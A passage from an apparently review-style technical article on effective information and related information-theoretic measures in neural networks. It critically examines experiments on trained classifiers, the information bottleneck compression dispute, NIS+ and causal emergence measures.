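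Zero redundancy between independent inputs is therefore a convention and not a theorem. The convention doesn't affect the earlier example of a unit that copies X₁ and ignores X₂, because X₂ carries no information about the unit's output. It also doesn't affect the theorem about the joint remainder, because that proof uses only entropies.

### Negative integrated information

Feedforward integrated information can be negative, unlike the remainder for a single target. Marrow and colleagues interpret a positive value as a sign that joint effects are mostly informative and a negative value as a sign that they are mostly noisy. The copied unit has a value of −1 bit with no noise and no joint effects, so a negative value doesn't always indicate noisy joint effects.

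The negative values come from adding up the outputs. EI_parts treats each output unit as a separate target, while EI treats the output layer as one. Adding and subtracting the EI from all the inputs to each output j separates the two effects:

integrated information = Σ (joint remainder for output j) − overlap

overlap = Σ EI(all inputs → j) − EI(all inputs → all outputs)

The first sum can't be negative, by the theorem of Yang and colleagues, so integrated information can be negative only if the overlap is positive, meaning that several outputs carry some of the same information about the inputs. A layer with a single output has no overlap, so its integrated information is never negative, however noisy the output is.

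Changing the examples slightly shows how the two terms behave:

| Mechanism | Sum of joint remainders | Overlap | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit copied twice | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The same, with 10% errors in each copy | 0 | 0.320 | −0.320 |
| One AND gate | 0.189 | 0 | 0.189 |
| Two identical AND gates | 0.377 | 0.811 | −0.434 |

If each copy independently has the wrong value 10% of the time, integrated information rises from −1 to −0.32 bits. If the copies were pure noise, it would be 0. Noise raises the value here, the opposite of what the interpretation suggests. Adding a second AND gate with the same inputs turns a positive value negative, although the inputs still act jointly on each output.

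Marrow and colleagues also state that EI and EI_parts are identical when each unit receives only one connection. The copied unit is a counterexample, because each of its two outputs receives one connection but EI_parts is twice EI. The two measures are equal if each output has its own input.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that randomising the inputs doesn't remove redundancy among the targets, and they mention one-to-many mappings as a source of it. Their system-level measure avoids the double counting by treating everything downstream as one target:

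EI(all inputs → all outputs) − Σ EI(i → all outputs)

This gives 1 bit for the XOR gate, 0.189 bits for the AND gate and 0 for the copied unit. In a test on six Boolean networks with eight nodes each, the value was very low for a fully connected network of copying units and highest for a network of XOR-like units. The measure needs more samples than EI_parts because it requires counting joint output states. With 8 bins per unit, one input and one output have 64 joint states, while one input and six outputs have about 2.1 million.

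## Experiments on trained networks

Marrow and colleagues were the first to track EI layer by layer while a network learned. They trained small classifiers on two standard data sets, Iris and MNIST. Iris contains four measurements of each flower, which the network uses to identify the flower as one of three species. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, which they shrank from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5. They also left out the digits 5 to 9, because computing EI accurately for a larger network would have taken too much computation.

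| | Iris | Reduced MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Units in each layer | 4, 5, 5, 3 | 25, 6, 6, 5 |
| Connections between successive layers | 20, 25, 15 | 150, 36, 30 |
| Examples per weight update | 10 | 50 |
| Passes through the training data | 4,000 | 500 |

The main networks used sigmoid units without biases. Training minimised the mean squared error by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. The initial weights came from a uniform distribution between −1/√m and 1/√m, where m is the number of inputs to a unit. Each task had three runs with different initial weights.

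### Changes during training

In both tasks, EI changed most while the loss, the error that training minimises, was falling fastest. Later, when the networks began to overfit and their performance on training and test data diverged, EI was roughly flat in every layer.

The causal plane plots layer degeneracy against sensitivity. In this plane, the MNIST layers moved more and ended up further apart than the Iris layers, whose paths followed the diagonal. In many runs, most commonly in hidden and output layers, sensitivity rose first and raised EI, then layer degeneracy rose and lowered it. Marrow and colleagues suggest that a network's causal structure comes to match its task. Classifying the digits requires a more complex transformation than classifying the Iris flowers, most of which can be separated by straight boundaries.

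Marrow and colleagues also varied the depth of the MNIST network. Versions with one and five hidden layers classified digits as accurately as the original, which had two. The single hidden layer moved a long way in the causal plane, but all five layers of the deeper network barely moved. They conclude that redundant layers add nothing to EI and can be identified by their lack of movement.

The MNIST networks developed more feedforward integrated information than the Iris networks. Marrow and colleagues say this is because the MNIST networks must learn the joint effects of several pixels, while the Iris networks can learn more linearly.

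Marrow and colleagues report that EI changed in broadly similar ways during training in networks with tanh and ReLU units, although the exact curves differed. The curves they show for these networks come from the reduced MNIST task. These findings extend the result about EI and the loss to other activation functions, but not the results about the causal plane or integrated information.

### Simpler explanations

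Marrow and colleagues ran each condition only three times and compared the curves mostly by eye. They describe the match between EI and the loss as qualitative and give no statistical test of it.

Gradient descent would produce a similar match between the loss and almost any quantity that depends on the weights. Let L be the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the learning rate. One update moves the weights a distance of η|∇L| and, to a first approximation, lowers the loss by η|∇L|². The weights therefore move fastest when the loss falls fastest, and anything calculated from them tends to change fastest then too. A useful comparison would be the sum of the squared weights. If that sum followed the loss as closely as EI does, EI's match with the loss would not be evidence of anything specific to causal structure.

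Sensitivity rises early in training because the initial weights are small. A single sigmoid connection has its highest EI at a weight of about 2.718, but the initial weights never exceed 0.5 in the Iris networks or 0.41 in the MNIST networks. At a weight of 0.5, the output of an isolated connection ranges only from 0.5 to 0.62. With 8 bins per unit, that whole range falls into one bin, so every connection starts with a sensitivity of zero, which can only increase. Finer bins would give a higher starting value, but it would still be well below the peak.

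The weights also have to grow for the network to do its task. An output of 0.95 requires a weighted sum of 2.94, but six inputs of at most 1, with weights of at most 0.41, give at most 2.45. As the weights grow, sensitivity increases. The EI of a layer can't exceed the capacity of its output units, so if sensitivity keeps increasing after EI levels off, layer degeneracy has to increase too. The order that Marrow and colleagues observed may therefore reflect the growth of the weights more than anything particular to the task.

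The Iris and MNIST networks differ in architecture as well as task. Sensitivity is a sum over connections, each of which carries at most 2 bits with 8 bins per unit. The maximum sensitivity of the three successive layers is therefore 40, 50 and 30 bits in the Iris network, and 300, 72 and 60 bits in the MNIST network. Sensitivities in the MNIST network can vary over a wider range and end up further apart, whatever the network learns. Training the MNIST network also took about five times as many weight updates. Training one architecture on an easy task and a hard one would separate the effect of the task from that of the layer sizes.

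Feedforward integrated information has the same problem. The first Iris layer computes five weighted sums from four inputs, so the sums can't all be independent. This overlap between outputs lowers integrated information. The 25-to-6 layer of the MNIST network has no such constraint. Its EI estimate is also relatively high because the sampling in effect leaves its inputs unbinned.

The result for redundant layers is the hardest to interpret. In a plain feedforward network, every layer is on the only path from the image to the answer. If the exact EI of one layer were zero, the network would give the same answer for every image. So none of the five hidden layers is redundant in the sense that the trained network could work without its signal. A layer may appear to have almost no EI because its activations differ by less than a bin, or because the axes of the plot cover a much wider range.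 All five layers barely moved in a network that classified well, so a lack of movement doesn't show that a layer is dispensable. The sigmoid function may explain some of this lack of movement, because its slope never exceeds 1/4, which tends to weaken the training signal as it passes back through each additional layer.

### The argument about generalisation

Marrow and colleagues argue that generalisation must by definition depend on causal structure, because a network's mechanism stays the same when the data change.

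The mechanism does fix the network's answer to every possible input. But whether the answers are correct also depends on which inputs occur and what their correct labels are:

test error = average over new examples (x, label) of [1 if f(x) ≠ label, otherwise 0]

Here f is the function the network computes. The same f can have low error on one data set and high error on another, so generalisation depends on both the mechanism and the task.

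EI depends on how well the outputs distinguish the inputs, but not on which output goes with which input. Suppose a network classifies 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 correctly, and someone reconnects its output units so that each digit's unit stands for the next digit, with 4 becoming 0. Every answer that was correct is now wrong, so the accuracy is at most 5%, but the EI, sensitivity, layer degeneracy and feedforward integrated information of every layer do not change.

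A layer can have the highest possible EI without contributing to the task. For example, six ReLU units that each copy a different unit of the previous layer transmit all 18 bits that six units with 8 bins can hold, but they do nothing to classify the image. A good classifier has to give many images the same answer. If a network always gives one of five clear answers, its EI from image to answer is at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, although its five output units could hold 15 bits. So neither high nor low EI is a general sign of a good classifier.

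During overfitting, training and test performance diverged but EI hardly changed, which is evidence against a close link between EI and generalisation. Marrow and colleagues interpret the flat EI curves to mean that the causal structure stopped changing once the network had fitted its task. If so, the causal structure, as EI measures it, doesn't account for the growing gap.

The experiments did not test whether effective information (EI) predicts test accuracy. A direct test would compare many networks that have the same architecture and training error but different test accuracy, and check whether EI predicts those differences better than simpler statistics, such as the size of the weights.

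### Balduzzi's theorem

Marrow and colleagues also mention a connection between EI and VC-entropy, a quantity from statistical learning theory that measures how flexible a set of classifiers is. The connection comes from Balduzzi (2011), in *Information, learning and falsification*. Balduzzi defines effective information for a single output y. For a deterministic function f with equally likely inputs, it is

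ei(f, y) = log₂(number of possible inputs) − log₂(number of inputs that lead to y)

The average over all outputs, weighted by how often each one occurs, is the EI of the function.

Balduzzi then applies the definition to a learning algorithm. The input is a list of labels, each +1 or −1, for l fixed examples. The algorithm looks for the classifier in a set F that fits the labels best, and its output is the error rate of that classifier. There are 2ˡ possible lists of labels, all equally likely. If F can reproduce N of them exactly, the VC-entropy is V = log₂ N, and

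ei(error = 0) = l − V

A perfect fit is informative only if there are labels the algorithm could not have fit. Suppose the examples are three points on a line, and F contains the classifiers that label every point above some threshold +1 and the rest −1. These classifiers can produce four of the eight possible lists of labels, so V is 2 bits and a perfect fit has an effective information of 1 bit. If F could produce all eight lists, the effective information would be 0 because the algorithm would fit any labels.

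A second result is that the average error over all possible lists of labels equals ½(1 − R), where R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well F can fit random labels. In the threshold example, the best classifier makes no mistake on four lists and one mistake on the other four, so the average error is 1/6 and R is 2/3. Balduzzi proves both results in a companion paper, *Falsification and future performance* (2011).

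VC-entropy and Rademacher complexity both appear in established bounds on a classifier's error on new data. This connects effective information (EI) to learning theory, but the connection concerns learning algorithms rather than network layers. The experimenter randomises the labels given to the algorithm instead of a layer's activations, and the result depends on all the classifiers the algorithm could have chosen. The EI of a layer depends on the weights that training produced, so a high EI in a trained layer gives no guarantee about its network's error on new data.

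The theorem also doesn't explain the puzzle that motivated Marrow and colleagues, which is why large networks generalise well even though they have enough parameters to memorise their training data. If a network can fit every possible list of labels, ei(error = 0) is zero and so provides no support for good performance on new data.

### Training a network to maximise effective information

Later work uses EI as a training objective. Zhang and Liu posed the problem of finding a simplified model of a system, with as much EI as possible, that still predicts the system's behaviour accurately. In *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2024), Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced NIS+ (Neural Information Squeezer Plus) to solve it. An encoder compresses the system's state x into a smaller state y, a second network predicts the next y, and a decoder turns this prediction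 back into a full state. Training maximises the EI of the second network.

Without the limit on prediction error, the encoder could ignore the data and the middle network could copy its input, which would give a high EI but no useful model.

NIS+ doesn't inject uniform noise during training. It gives each observation a weight instead:

w(x) = uniform density of y / density of y in the data

NIS+ weights each observation in inverse proportion to the data density, so if one region of states occurs four times as often as another, each observation from it counts a quarter as much. The density is estimated with kernel density estimation, which smooths the observed points into a continuous distribution. With these weights, NIS+ trains a reverse network to recover each compressed state from the next one, since mutual information is high when the past can be inferred from the future. Reweighting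 gives no information about how the system responds in states that never occur.

The first test used a standard model of an epidemic, in which each person is healthy, is infected, or has recovered or died. Yang and colleagues added noise to the data and trained several networks to predict ten steps ahead. In one version, they removed the training data in which a third or less of the population was still healthy, but tested the networks on the full range. NIS+ predicted better than an ordinary feedforward network and a variational autoencoder, another network that compresses its input. Its advantage was larger when part of the training data was missing.

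Maximising EI was only one reason for this success. The other networks still didn't match NIS+ when Yang and colleagues added the same reweighting and reverse prediction to them. The older NIS, which doesn't maximise EI, also outperformed these networks. Yang and colleagues conclude that the encoder needs to be invertible, meaning that its input can be recovered exactly from its output before the compression step discards some dimensions. NIS and NIS+ share this design, so comparing them gives the best evidence about the effect of maximising EI.

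The comparison used a simulation of 16 flocking birds. During training, all the birds started inside a circle. In the tests they started on larger circles, and NIS+ had smaller prediction errors than NIS at every radius. This is more direct evidence than anything in the 2020 study that maximising EI can help a model generalise. The evidence applies to models that predict how a system changes over time, where the input and output describe the same variables.

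The results from brain scans are less favourable, because the model with higher EI per dimension predicted less accurately. Yang and colleagues applied NIS+ to recordings of 830 people who watched the same film clip, using 800 people for training and 30 for testing. Prediction errors grew more slowly with a 27-dimensional compressed state than with a one-dimensional state. But EI per dimension was higher with one dimension, and Yang and colleagues preferred that model, suggesting that the 27-dimensional model had overfitted. Overfitting is unlikely to explain better predictions on people whose data were not used in training.

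Yuan and colleagues consider it an open question whether EI can improve generalisation in machine learning more broadly. In the preprint of the NIS+ paper, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) mention image classification and language understanding only as possible extensions.

### A learned air-quality model

The 2026 decomposition of EI into individual and joint effects has been applied to one network trained on real measurements. Yang and colleagues trained a small feedforward network to predict ozone levels at monitoring stations in Hangzhou, China, 12 hours ahead. Its inputs were ozone, fine particles (PM2.5) and eight weather variables. They randomised the inputs to the trained network and measured how much information each station's pollution levels gave about the ozone predicted at other stations.

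A few strong connections dominated the ozone results. Station 1231A affected the predictions for at least five others. For fine particles, the strongest connections came from a station at Zhejiang Agricultural University. Ozone and fine particles at the same station also had joint effects on predicted ozone elsewhere, but these were weaker than the main individual effects.

Yang and colleagues stress that these are properties of the trained network, not the atmosphere. Their inputs leave out emissions from traffic and industry, which affect both pollutants. If two stations receive pollution from the same source, their readings may be correlated, and the network can learn to predict the second station's ozone from the first station's readings. Randomising the first station's input then changes the prediction, even though changing the actual air there might not affect the second station.

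This application also measures effects from the network's inputs to its final predictions, so it provides no information about individual hidden layers.

### Larger networks

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of EI by uniform noise injection in a trained convolutional network, transformer or language model. Marrow and colleagues listed convolutional and recurrent networks as future work in 2020, but wide layers are difficult to measure because they have so many joint states.

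The closest proposal for transformers comes from Krasnovsky (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*. A transformer circuit is a group of components that appear to carry out a particular task together. Krasnovsky's score is meant to indicate whether a circuit is working coherently on a given prompt. Part of it is a substitute for EI:

EI_G = ½ ln det(I + αJᵀJ)

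J is the circuit's Jacobian matrix, I is the identity matrix, and α is the variance of the input perturbations divided by the variance of the noise. Unlike Zhang and Liu's determinant formula, this one works for layers with different numbers of inputs and outputs and is never negative. But it describes small Gaussian perturbations around the activations that one prompt produces, so its value can change from prompt to prompt. It therefore lacks the independence from data that motivated the use of EI in networks.

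Krasnovsky tested the score only on an artificial six-node circuit and left tests on language models for later. The score fell as the noise increased, but with each increase Krasnovsky also replaced some of the circuit's weights with random ones. The EI term fell because of the changed weights, since α stayed the same throughout.

Researchers have applied data-based measures to larger layers. *Shannon observables* (2025) analyses redundancy in a convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, with up to 2,048 units in a layer. When the narrowest layer had 128 units, redundancy in every layer except the first rose rapidly during the first pass through the data and then stayed mostly constant. These values describe the network's activity on its training images, so they do not measure EI.

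## Where effective information and mutual information on data disagree

Suppose a unit has four input states, 0 to 3, and fires at 2 or above, while a second unit fires only at 3. The mutual information between input and output, in bits, depends on how often each state occurs:

| Input distribution | Fires at 2 or above | Fires only at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All four states equally often (EI) | 1 | 0.811 |
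| 90% state 0, 10% state 3 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Only states 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| States 0 and 3, equally often | 1 | 1 |
| States 2 and 3, equally often | 0 | 1 |
| Whichever gives the most information (channel capacity) | 1 | 1 |

If the data contain only states 0 and 3, the two units always give the same output, so the data can't distinguish them. Their EI differs because EI also counts state 2, where only the first unit fires. Data can also reverse the ranking. The first unit has the higher EI, but if the data are split evenly between states 2 and 3, it always fires and so transmits nothing, while the second transmits 1 bit.

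On data split evenly between 0 and 3, the second unit transmits 1 bit, which exceeds its EI but not its channel capacity.

A short calculation shows when the data push the information above EI. Let e(x) be the effect information of state x, and E the effect distribution under uniform inputs. If p(x) is the frequency of x in the data and E_p is the resulting distribution of outputs, then

I(X;Y) on data = Σ p(x) e(x) − D(E_p ‖ E)

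EI is the plain average of e(x) over all states. Mutual information on data is higher than EI when weighting the states by their frequency in the data raises this average by more than the second term subtracts. The second unit has the same values of e(x) as the AND gate, 2 bits for state 3 and 0.415 bits for each of the others. If the data are split evenly between states 0 and 3, the mutual information is 1.208 − 0.208 = 1 bit. With 90% of the data in state 0 and the rest in state 3, it is 0.574 − 0.105 = 0.469 bits.

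### The information plane

The main research programme built on mutual information on data is the information bottleneck. Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced it in 1999 as a way to compress one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. For a network layer, the aim is to minimise

I(input; layer) − β I(layer; label)

Here the input is what the whole network receives, such as an image, and the label is the correct answer. A larger β puts more weight on keeping information about the label. In 2015, Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed tracking each layer's position during training in the information plane, a plot with I(input; layer) on the horizontal axis and I(layer; label) on the vertical axis.

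The horizontal axis, I(input; layer), differs from a layer's EI in the variables it compares as well as in their distribution. It compares the layer with the network's input, while EI compares the layer with the one before it. In a feedforward network, I(input; layer) can never rise from one layer to the next, because no layer can recover information that an earlier one lost. EI can rise, because the experimenter randomises the input to each layer separately. For example, a layer that gives the same output for every input has an EI of zero, but the next layer can still have a high EI.

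In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked small tanh networks in the information plane during training. The task was to sort the 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. In the main experiment, they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights on 85% of the patterns. They sorted each unit's activation into 30 bins.

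For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Then, over thousands of passes, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second period the compression phase and believed it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. They attributed the compression to the randomness of training on small batches. Early in training, different batches push the weights in similar directions. Later, the differences between batches dominate and the weights drift at random, which they argued erases details of the input that the task doesn't need. But networks trained on only 5% of the patterns also lost information about the label during this phase.

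In this experiment the data are uniform over the network's binary input states, so I(input; layer) is the EI of all the layers up to that point, treated as a single mechanism. The compression phase was therefore a fall in that EI. The two measures differ only inside the network, where the input patterns produce activations that are no longer uniform.

### The dispute over compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and found the same compression. When they replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers, information about the input only rose. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same contrast.

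For a single hidden unit with a normally distributed input, the mutual information between the input and the binned activation depends on the weight and the activation function. At a small weight, a tanh unit's activations stay close to 0 and fill few bins. Raising the weight spreads them over more bins, which increases the information. At a very large weight, nearly every activation falls in the lowest or the highest bin, which leaves about 1 bit, the sign of the input. A tanh unit whose weight grows during training can therefore gain information and then lose it. A ReLU unit outputs 0 for half of the inputs and spreads the rest over a wider range as the weight grows, so its information keeps increasing.

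The EI of a single tanh connection follows the same course. The curves differ for ReLU because Marrow and colleagues fix the range of activations, which gives EI a peak, whereas Saxe and colleagues extend the bins to the largest activation. Whether a ReLU unit appears to compress therefore depends on how the researcher treats large activations, even when the inputs are randomised.

Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposed cause of compression. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every update used the whole training set, which leaves no randomness between batches. Nor did compression go reliably with generalisation:

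| Network | Compressed? | Generalised well? |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, 85% of the patterns | Yes | Yes |
| Tanh, 30% of the patterns | Yes | No, it overfitted modestly |
| Linear, little overtraining | No | Yes |
| Linear, heavy overtraining | No | No |

In another test, 30 inputs mattered to the task and 70 were irrelevant. A linear network lost information about the irrelevant inputs as it learned the task, although its total information about the input did not fall. This total can hide selective compression, and so can the EI of a whole layer.

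Researchers on both sides then changed how they measured mutual information. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* found compression in networks without saturating activation functions when the bins adapted to the activations, but the amount varied widely with the starting weights. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. Goldfeld and colleagues found that noisy networks compress in some cases, and that clustering drives the changes there too. Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, used a formula from statistical physics to study larger nonlinear networks and concluded that the link between compression and generalisation "remains elusive".

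The most direct recent evidence comes from Nothnagel and Geiger. They trained 375 networks with binary hidden units, which need no binning, and mainly analysed layers narrow enough for reliable estimates. Most of the networks compressed, and in a large majority of the experiments a layer's information about the input ended at least 25% below its maximum.

Nothnagel and Geiger then compared that final information with validation accuracy across different starting weights and regularisation strengths. In 12 of 19 combinations of data set, architecture and layer, the correlation was significantly positive, so more compressed networks tended to be less accurate. It was significantly negative in four and not significant in three. They suggest that a layer can compress by dropping only irrelevant details or by also losing information about the task.

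Other recent work tries to explain compression through geometry. In neural collapse, the activations for all examples of one class converge towards a single point. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) uses the shrinking variation within each class to bound the superfluous information about the input, which would explain why compression occurs late in training. However, *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova et al., 2026) describes attempts to link information compression to neural collapse as inconclusive so far.

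*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) responds to Saxe and colleagues by reformulating the bottleneck, and the new version shows a compression phase for five activation functions. Because the reformulation changes the quantity being measured, Saxe and colleagues' result about the original quantity still holds. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the approach to language models and describes their training as lossy compression.

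As of late 2026, the evidence is that compression is common but not universal, and doesn't reliably indicate generalisation. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) reflects this by presenting the two phases as a finding about particular networks and a particular estimator.

### Shared difficulties

EI has several of the same problems as this programme. Both EI and mutual information on data generally need bins or noise to stay finite. Saxe and colleagues point out that, as a result, networks that compute the same function, and therefore generalise identically, can have different information values.

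EI can also change when the network's function stays the same. Suppose two successive ReLU connections each have a weight of 1, a range from 0 to 1 and 8 bins. Each has an EI of 3 bits. Changing the first weight to 1/2 and the second to 2 leaves the output unchanged for every input, but the first connection's EI falls to 2 bits and the second's to 1.72 bits. This happens because EI depends on how the network passes information from layer to layer at the chosen precision, not just on the function it computes.

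Binning also affects how both measures change during training. In Nothnagel and Geiger's binary networks, information about the input often started at its maximum, whereas binned information in ordinary networks rises at first. They suggest that small initial weights produce small activations, which fill only a few bins in an ordinary network but already form varied patterns in a binary one. This supports the simpler explanation for the early rise in EI and sensitivity that Marrow and colleagues observed.

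Neither measure reflects how complicated a function is. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby note that shuffling the input patterns leaves mutual information unchanged, so mutual information alone can't separate simple rules from nearly random ones. They address this by adding a little noise to the rule, so that inputs near the boundary between classes get less certain labels. With 12 binary inputs, EI is 1 bit both for a unit that copies the first input and for a unit that fires when an odd number of inputs are on, although the second unit's output depends on all 12.

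### What effective information avoids

EI does not depend on which data set is used or how much data is available. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that an earlier study used layers of 20 binary units, which have about a million possible states, too many for reliable estimates from MNIST's 70,000 images. To compute EI, the experimenter can run all of these states through the next layer without using any images.

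This advantage disappears in layers with too many states to list or sample. Eight units with 8-bit activations have about 10¹⁹ joint states, and Nothnagel and Geiger estimate that measuring entropy reliably would take about 10³⁵ samples. Convolutional networks are also hard to analyze with the information plane. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a 2020 estimator for these networks did not scale to the widths of standard architectures such as VGG and ResNet.

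The formula that Gabrié and colleagues use may offer an alternative to sampling. It gives the mutual information between adjacent layers, assuming that the inputs are independent, as they are after a noise injection. With uniform inputs and a little added noise, it could in principle estimate the EI of a wide layer. However, it also assumes that the weight matrices are random in a particular sense, and Gabrié and colleagues had to constrain training to keep that assumption plausible.

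### Different questions

The two measures can be far apart in practice, as they were in one of Nothnagel and Geiger's networks. It classified MNIST digits with 96.8% accuracy, and its last hidden layer had ten binary units. After training, the mutual information between that layer and the image was only slightly above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, which suggests that the images produced mostly ten patterns, one for each digit.

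Mutual information on data between this layer and the next depends almost entirely on how the output units respond to those ten patterns. EI weights all 1,024 patterns equally, so the ten together get less than 1% of the weight. Retraining the output units could change how they respond to most of the other patterns, and so change the EI, without changing any answer on the images.

Mutual information on data is the right measure of what a layer carries about the inputs it receives. I(layer; label) measures how much of that information concerns the task. In a problem with ten digit classes, it can't exceed 3.32 bits, and it reaches this value only if the digits are equally common and the layer separates them perfectly. It is still a correlation, because the layer and the label both depend on the image and the layer doesn't cause the label.

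EI measures what a layer would transmit from any of its states, including those that never occur in the data. It can therefore reveal a difference like the one between the two four-state units before that difference appears in any data. But EI has no term for the label, so it can't be used to tell whether the transmitted information is useful.

*The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) brings interventions into the bottleneck framework. It builds on causal information gain, a measure that Simoes and colleagues proposed:

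causal information gain = H(Y) on data − average H(Y | do(x))

The first term comes from the data, but the experimenter chooses how often to impose each x in the second term. For a noiseless unit the second term is zero, so the gain equals the output's entropy on the data, whatever interventions the experimenter chooses. On the data with 90% state 0 and 10% state 3, both four-state units have a gain of 0.469 bits even if the interventions are uniform.

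The gain can also be negative. Suppose a unit is always off in states 0 and 1 but fires with probability 0.5 in states 2 and 3. If the data contain only states 0 and 1, H(Y) is zero, but the average uncertainty under uniform interventions is 0.5 bits, so the gain is −0.5 bits. EI is never negative because both of its terms use the same distribution.

### "Causal" measures of observed activity

Not every measure called "effective information" involves an intervention. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, use it as a general term for the information lost when an analyst divides a system into parts. They distinguish "causal" measures of integrated information, which assume a maximum-entropy past state, from "dynamical" or "empirical" ones, which use the states that the system visits by itself. In their empirical measures, effective information involves no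 randomisation.

Balduzzi and Tononi's integrated information can be calculated with two formulas that agree when past states are uniformly distributed. The first takes the information that the whole system's present gives about its past and subtracts the same quantity for each part. The second adds up the parts' uncertainties about their own pasts and subtracts the whole's uncertainty about its past. If the observed distribution of states is used instead, the two results differ by the statistical dependence among the parts at a single moment, and only the first can be negative.

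"Causal emergence" also has two meanings. Hoel and colleagues use it when a coarse description of a system has a higher EI than a detailed one. In a separate line of research, the term refers to a property of observed activity. The main tool in that research is integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) set out in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*.

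ΦID starts from the mutual information between the present and future states of two parts of a system. Present and future information can each be redundant, unique to the first part, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 components, as *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) explains. Researchers call it downward causation when present synergy predicts the future of a single part, and causal decoupling when it predicts only the future of the whole.

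Neither component requires causation in the interventional sense. Suppose an outside signal controls two binary units. The units are equal when the signal is 0 and different when it is 1, and which of the two possible states they take is random at each step. The signal keeps its value 90% of the time from one step to the next. Neither unit alone predicts anything, but the two together reveal the signal, which gives 0.531 bits about whether they will match at the next step. ΦID classifies all of this as causal decoupling. However, overwriting both units doesn't affect their next state, so the EI from one step to the next is zero.

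A faster test for causal emergence also gives a positive result here. It takes a property of the whole, V, and subtracts what each part predicts about the future of V from what V itself predicts:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(part now; V next)

If V indicates whether the units match, Ψ is 0.531 bits. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) state in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* that information measures of this kind capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms. Their paper addresses cases where Ψ is too low. Ψ repeatedly subtracts information shared by several parts, so in large systems it can be negative even when the whole has synergistic information. They correct this by adding the shared information back step by step.

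Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, drop the word "causal" and treat emergence as synergistic information about outcomes that matter to a task. They describe an analysis of language models that found synergy concentrated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. The claim that the synergistic attention heads matter to the model's behaviour is based on a separate intervention, in which removing them harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant heads did.

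The synergistic components are also the least certain part of the result. Their values depend on the chosen definition of redundancy, and *DIPHINE* (2026) proves that the component from present synergy to future synergy is the hardest of the 16 to estimate.

### Causal emergence in reinforcement learning

Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, used ΦID to study agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The six tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a simplified version of Minecraft called Crafter. On each task they trained feedforward and recurrent networks with two learning algorithms, 10 times per combination and for a million steps per run. They paused each run 21 times to test the agent on 10 episodes, which makes 50,400 episodes in all. (The paper gives 5,000 steps between tests, but 21 tests in a million steps implies about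 50,000.)

They measured a layer of 64 units that feeds the part of the network that selects actions. They transformed the activations to make them approximately Gaussian, divided the units into two groups and averaged each group. They calculated causal emergence as the sum of downward causation and causal decoupling between the two averages.

The first test was whether causal emergence changed in the direction associated with higher reward, which was scored from −1 to 1. Over whole trajectories, the scores were 0.99 for the pendulum, 1.00 for a lunar lander, 0.86, 0.35 and 0.49 for three walking tasks, and −0.95 for Crafter. From one step to the next, the scores were close to zero. The whole-trajectory scores beat those of random projections but did not differ significantly from those of standard statistics such as entropy.

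Pigozzi and Levin used measurements from the first 20% of each run to predict the final reward. Causal emergence predicted it better than any single standard statistic in all six tasks. All the standard statistics combined predicted it better than causal emergence in four tasks, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding causal emergence to the combined statistics improved the predictions in three tasks and didn't worsen them in the others. Causal emergence may therefore be a useful early indicator, although each task had only 40 runs. They acknowledge that their results can't establish whether it drives learning.

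The feedforward agents show why the name is misleading. Their 64 units have no connection to their own next state, so they can affect it only through the agent's action, which changes its surroundings. But the state of the surroundings also drives the present activations and, through its own dynamics, the next ones. A falling pendulum is a common cause of successive activations even if the agent's action has no effect on it. The measure can also change when an agent encounters different situations, even if its weights stay the same.

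### The measures compared

The table below describes trained networks with fixed weights. "Shared causes" refers to the confounding that makes unconnected units look connected. The entries for complete layers assume a feedforward network without skip connections.

| Measure | Input distribution | Can shared causes distort it? | Depends on the data set? | Refers to the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
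| EI | Uniform, set by intervention | No | No | No |
| Channel capacity | Whichever maximises information, set by intervention | No | No | No |
| Information flow (Ay and Polani) | Frequencies from the data, set by intervention | No | Yes | No |
| Causal information gain | Chosen by the experimenter, with a baseline from the data | No | Yes | Only if the effect is a task outcome |
| Mutual information between complete adjacent layers | Data | No | Yes | No |
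| Mutual information between single units | Data | Yes | Yes | No |
| I(input; layer) | Data | No | Yes | No |
| I(layer; label) | Data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal emergence by ΦID | Observed activity | Yes | Yes | No |

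## Whether the uniform distribution is the right choice

A measure that doesn't depend on a data set needs some other rule for weighting the input states. EI gives each of the n input states a probability of 1/n. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel defends this choice by arguing that it makes the result depend only on the transition matrix. Chvykov and Hoel go further and call uniform interventions conceptually necessary for defining information in a causal model.

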